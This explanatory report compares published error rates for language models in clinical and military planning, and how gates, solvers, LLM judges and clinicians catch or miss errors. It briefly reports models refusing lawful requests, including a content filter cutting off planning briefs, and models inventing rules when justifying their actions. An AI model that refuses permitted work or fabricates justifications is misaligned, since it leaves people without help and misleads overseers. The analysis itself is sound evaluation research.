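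Complaints and incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. Drug regulators have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how often a side effect occurs. For some side effects that appear only after a drug is on sale, companies instead apply the rule of three to the number of patients in the earlier trials.

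To evaluate voting, the hospital needs to know which wrong samples agreed, so its log should record each sample's answer, not only whether it was right. Gui and colleagues examined logs that showed only whether each sample was right on graduate-level questions. They found that adding the number of unusable answers and the available options more than halved the uncertainty about voting accuracy. Complete counts of each answer removed that uncertainty for the stored samples. The log should also record the versions of the model, prompt and rules behind each plan. When any of them changes, the count of clean trials restarts at zero, unless the hospital has evidence that the change does not affect the errors it is counting.

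## Errors measured in medical and military planning

A hospital that has not yet run its own tests may look for error rates from similar work. Researchers have published rates for medicine and military staff work, but they counted very different things. To interpret any of these figures, a reader needs to know the task, the rules that applied, who labelled the results, how many cases there were, and what the safeguard changed.

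### Finding faults in clinical rules

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) introduces CIV-Bench, a benchmark of 832 small, synthetic sets of clinical rules. Each set has a safety property that the rules should guarantee, such as never recommending two drugs that are dangerous together. The rules break the property in 612 of the sets. A program determined this by checking every input or every reachable sequence of events, so the labels do not depend on opinion, although a physician chose the properties. The benchmark tests the rules that would surround a planner and contains no plans written by a language model.

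| Method | Faulty rule sets found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Seconds per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 612 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 602 | 11 | 30.2 |
| 1,000 random tests | 569 | 0 | 0.004 |

GPT-5.5 did as well as the solver, but its score shows only how well it performs on average, while the solver's proofs cover every input. Those proofs still depend on the software around the solver, which for a time reported timeouts as proofs of safety. The researchers found the bug by comparing the software's verdicts with the labels.

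Most of the faults that random testing missed appeared only after a particular sequence of visits. In one, the rules close a patient's documented social need after several visits, even though nobody has addressed it. Suppose a fault appears only after six particular events in order, and six events are possible at each step. A random sequence of six events has a 1 in 46,656 chance of triggering it, so 1,000 such tests have only about a 2% chance of finding it.

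Three physicians also judged 30 of the rule sets without tools. By majority vote, they found 16 of 20 faults and raised one false alarm, while the solver and GPT-5.5 found all 20. The physicians caught every fault that involved up to three interacting conditions but only one of the four that involved six. A hospital should therefore not rely on expert reading alone to find faults that arise when many rules interact.

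The researchers also translated three published guidelines into formal rules and planted a mistake in a copy of each. One guideline requires urgent treatment in pregnancy if either of two blood pressure readings is very high. When the researchers changed "or" to "and" in the copy, the solver produced an example of a patient with one very high reading whom the altered rules would leave untreated.

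The paper proposes a ranking of content guardrails, runtime monitors, solver-verified rules and small proved cores by the kind of evidence each provides. It measured only the solver-verified rules directly and used the two judges as a substitute for content guardrails. The results therefore do not show how many bad plans a runtime monitor or a proved core would stop.

### Rule checks on clinical advice

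In *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, Wu, Nagori and Kamaleswaran (2026) placed five rule-based gates between a clinical model and its users. The gates check an answer's format, authority, completeness, tool calls and consistency. If an answer fails, the software sends it back to the model for repair. If the repair also fails, a clinician takes over.

In the largest test, Llama 3.1 70B answered 2,935 scenarios built from 645 patient encounters at three hospital sites. Without the gates, 24.9% of its answers broke a rule. With the gates, users received 98.0% of the answers, and none of those broke a rule. By the rule of three, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate is about 0.1%, or 0.5% if each encounter counts as one trial.

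Like VerAct's medication limits, these gates enforce only written rules. An emergency physician who did not know the gates' verdicts reviewed 30 released answers and rated five potentially harmful, including two that were potentially catastrophic. The errors included a misread laboratory result, a missed neurological emergency and an unsuitable drug, none of which the gates were designed to catch. With one reviewer and 30 answers, the true share of potentially harmful answers could be anywhere from 7% to 34%, but even 7% is far above the rate of rule violations.

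The gates also depend on having a clinician available. When the software had to release answers it could not repair, the violation rate for Llama 3.1 70B rose to 2.4%. In smaller tests without a clinician, the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at or below 1.5%, while the rate for Qwen 2.5 7B reached 44% to 50%. With a clinician, Qwen's rate stayed below 3%, but only because the gates withheld more than half of its answers. The repair step fixed fewer than 10% of Qwen's failures, compared with 75% to 96% for several other models, because Qwen often wrote answers in a broken format that the step could not read. A hospital that tests these gates by day, with clinicians on call, could therefore get a very different error rate at night if none are available.

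*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examines a system in routine use at 16 Kenyan clinics, where clinicians could ask GPT-4o for advice on diagnosis and treatment. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 consultations from July to September 2024. They judged that 99% of the responses fully or mostly followed local guidelines, but that 115 (7.8%) contained potentially harmful recommendations. Only 14 responses departed from the guidelines, so the physicians must have judged that at least 101 of the 115 potentially harmful responses fully or mostly followed them.

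The clinicians were the only safeguard, and they appeared to follow the harmful advice fully or partly in 67 of the 115 cases, a false accept rate of 58% if we treat them as a verifier. Some might have chosen the same treatment without the advice, but the study had no comparison group to test this. The model's advice also reduced or removed a risk in the clinician's own notes in 118 consultations, and follow-up reviews found no patient injured by the harmful advice.

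A language model can also act as the filter. *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance* reports that such a filter improved the advice from open models only, and that some harmful errors still got through.

### When the plan leaves something out

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, counted missing advice as well as bad advice. They built 100 cases from messages in which primary care physicians asked specialists for help. Three physicians rated every plausible action in each case, 4,249 actions in all. A language model matched each AI system's plan to these ratings, and it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

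In the 2026 tests, between 2.9% and 24.6% of each AI system's plans could have caused severe harm if followed exactly. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The grading model often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it, so a physician might have filled some of these gaps without noticing them.

Having one model review another's plan did not always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review. Teams of models from different companies did better than one company's models reviewing their own work, as one would expect if related models miss the same errors. In a separate experiment, 101 physicians wrote better plans with AI help but often left out good suggestions from GPT-5.4. Reviewers can therefore err by accepting harmful advice, as in Kenya, or by leaving out useful advice,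 as these physicians did.

### Repeated recommendations for cancer treatment

Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, gave four models summaries of 107 cases of liver, bile duct or pancreatic cancer. They asked each model four times whether to start with surgery, chemotherapy, radiation, surveillance or further tests. They then compared the answers with the decisions that the hospital's tumour board, a meeting of specialists, had made.

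The voting results exclude cases in which two answers tied for first place. The last column of the table includes them as mismatches.

| Model | First answer matched the board | Average over four answers | Vote matched, ties left out | Vote matched, ties as mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 64.3% | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 68.2% | 62.9% | 68.0% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.3% | 72.4% | 74.5% | 71.0% |
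| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6% | 59.3% | 66.3% | 60.7% |

With ties counted as mismatches, voting changed every model's result by less than two percentage points compared with its average answer. Voting appears to have helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 much more when compared with its first answers alone, because those were unusually poor. If the hospital sent ties to the board, it would refer 5% to 9% of cases, and between a quarter and a third of the remaining answers would still differ from the board's.

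The board chose chemotherapy in 77 of the 107 cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the board's choice 72% of the time. The models were worst at identifying when to operate, which is probably the more consequential decision.

A mismatch is not always a mistake, because the board also weighs matters that the summaries may leave out. In 17 cases, the first answers of all four models differed from the board's decision. Such cases were more common when the board had little confidence in its decision, though only seven cases fell into that low-confidence group. A model's samples can also agree perfectly on a question that divides experts. For one of the five sarcoma cases in *The imitation game*, agreement among 21 cancer centres was only 14.3%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the same recommendation all 21 times.

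### Military mission analysis

Mission analysis is the stage of military planning in which a staff defines the problem before anyone proposes a solution. Because it has no single right answer, *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) graded written briefs against checklists. Planning experts wrote ten fictional scenarios, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 pass-or-fail checklist items. Some items describe points a brief should make, and others describe mistakes it should avoid.

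The best of 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the main group of 16 models, briefs included 58% of the required points stated outright in a single document, 49% of those that needed several documents, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. At least 60% of the failures were omissions, and fewer than 2% were clearly wrong or unsupported statements. More reasoning did not reliably improve results.

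A check that looks only for false statements would therefore miss most of these failures. The hospital can detect that patient 17 is missing because it has a list of patients, but it has no list of the questions somebody should have asked, such as whether the receiving hospital's generator is also at risk of flooding.

Each brief also contained about four mistakes from the checklist, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. This count is less certain than the count of omissions. GPT-5.6 graded the briefs, and four trained planners checked a sample. For 22 verdicts about the most serious mistakes, the model marked a mistake in 10 of the 22, while most planners marked a mistake in only 2. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the disagreement to confusing wording, which they corrected in 13 items before the main test. The model and the planners agreed much better on required points.

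The planners also often disagreed with one another, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.42. None of them wrote a brief, so the study has no human staff score for comparison. It also did not test any safeguards, so it is unknown how many of the omissions a second reader or a staged check would catch.

### Questions about military law

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models know US rules on the law of war, the use of force and professional ethics. It used 519 multiple-choice questions with three options each, so guessing would score about 33%. Language models wrote the questions from official texts, and people checked the questions. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. These are old models, and the researchers deliberately included many small ones.

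The study also counted refusals, because a model that declines a lawful request leaves the person without help. The highest refusal rate was 1.7% (nine questions), and most models refused none. The count includes any reply that did not match one of the three options, so some "refusals" may have been formatting errors. Refusals can be more common in long tasks. In MA-Bench, a content filter cut off nine of Claude Fable 5.1's briefs: all five attempts at one scenario and four of five at another.

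Johns and colleagues also write that some models invented rules when asked to justify their actions. They give no rate, and their scoring could not have produced one because it recorded only which option a model chose. They add that the benchmark does not measure long-term planning or coordination over several steps. A model with a high score can recognize the right rule among three options but might still fail to apply it late in a long plan.

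### Reading the claims for sdLM

Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, describe a planning model with a "doctrinal consistency layer". The name suggests a constraint layer, but the mechanism is a penalty during training:

`penalty = 0.15 × distance(output, doctrine)`

The distance is measured between numerical representations of the model's text and of key principles. Like any training penalty, this one does not block a plan that breaks a rule. The paper reports that removing the layer lowers doctrinal consistency from 91.2% to 78.3%.

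The 91.2% is *precision*, the share of positive results that are correct. A row for false positives gives 8.8%, which is simply 100% minus 91.2%. A false accept rate has a different denominator, the number of bad items. The paper does not make clear what counts as a positive result. Suppose it means that the system accepted a statement as consistent with doctrine. The paper also gives a *recall* of 87.6%, which would then be the share of good statements accepted. The false accept rate depends on how many of the statements were bad:

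| Bad statements among 1,000 | Good ones accepted | Bad ones accepted | False accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 438 | 42 | 8% |
| 200 | 701 | 68 | 34% |
| 100 | 788 | 76 | 76% |

All three rows have a precision of 91.2%. In another passage, the system's task is to find contradictions in doctrine. If the figures measure that task, 8.8% of the contradictions the system reports are false alarms, and it misses 12.4% of the real ones.

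The 1.2% figure for "severe violations" also needs a denominator. If it is 1.2% of plans, about one plan in 83 contains a severe violation. If it is 1.2% of statements, and violations are independent, about 70% of plans with 100 statements contain at least one.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions, because Imanov and colleagues withhold the model weights and what they call classified training data. The paper describes a training set of 2 billion tokens but reports processing 2.048 trillion in training, which implies about 1,000 passes over the same text. It is dated January 2026 but lists a model version from the last quarter of that year. A panel of 47 strategists scored the results, and 47 strategists, apparently the same people, had annotated the training plans. The paper usefully describes a proposed design, but its results should not be used to estimate how often military plans are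 wrong.

### How far the figures can be compared

The other studies give more detail about their methods, but their percentages still measure different things.

| Study | What counts as one case | What counts as an error | Who or what decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIV-Bench | A set of rules | A fault that the method missed | An exhaustive search |
| Wu and colleagues, five gates | An answer | A broken written rule | The gates' own rules |
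| Agweyu and colleagues | A consultation | A harmful recommendation | Physicians |
| Wu and colleagues, NOHARM | A patient case | A severe omission or wrong action | A model, using physicians' ratings |
| Jo and colleagues | A treatment decision | A difference from the board's choice | The tumour board |
| Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | A checklist item | A missing point or a listed mistake | A model, using planners' checklists |
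| Johns and colleagues | A question | A wrong option | Official texts |

The best model in MA-Bench got 38% of items wrong, while the worst system in NOHARM made severe errors in 24.6% of cases. These rates can't be used to compare the reliability of military briefs and medical plans, because one counts individual items and the other counts cases with severe errors. Every brief in MA-Bench missed some of the required points, so the error rate for whole briefs would be 100%.

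The labelling method also affects which errors are found. MA-Bench and NOHARM start from a list of what a plan should contain, so they record every omission. The physicians in Kenya looked for actively harmful recommendations, and the most common problem they found was unsuitable medication. These results do not show that omissions were rarer in Kenya.

Comparisons within one study are safer because the cases and labels are the same. For example, the five gates clearly reduced rule violations for Llama 3.1 70B. Human results on the same task also help, but differences between small counts can arise by chance. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, reviewers found a high potential for harm in eight of 256 poisoning records written by DeepSeek, five of 256 by ChatGPT and two of 256 by physicians. The paper reports a significant difference (p = 0.02), but a standard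 chi-squared test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.16.

The same term can refer to different quantities. *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* defines "self-consistency" as the share of runs that give the *correct* answer, so a model that gives the same wrong answer in all ten runs scores 0%, although its agreement is 100%.
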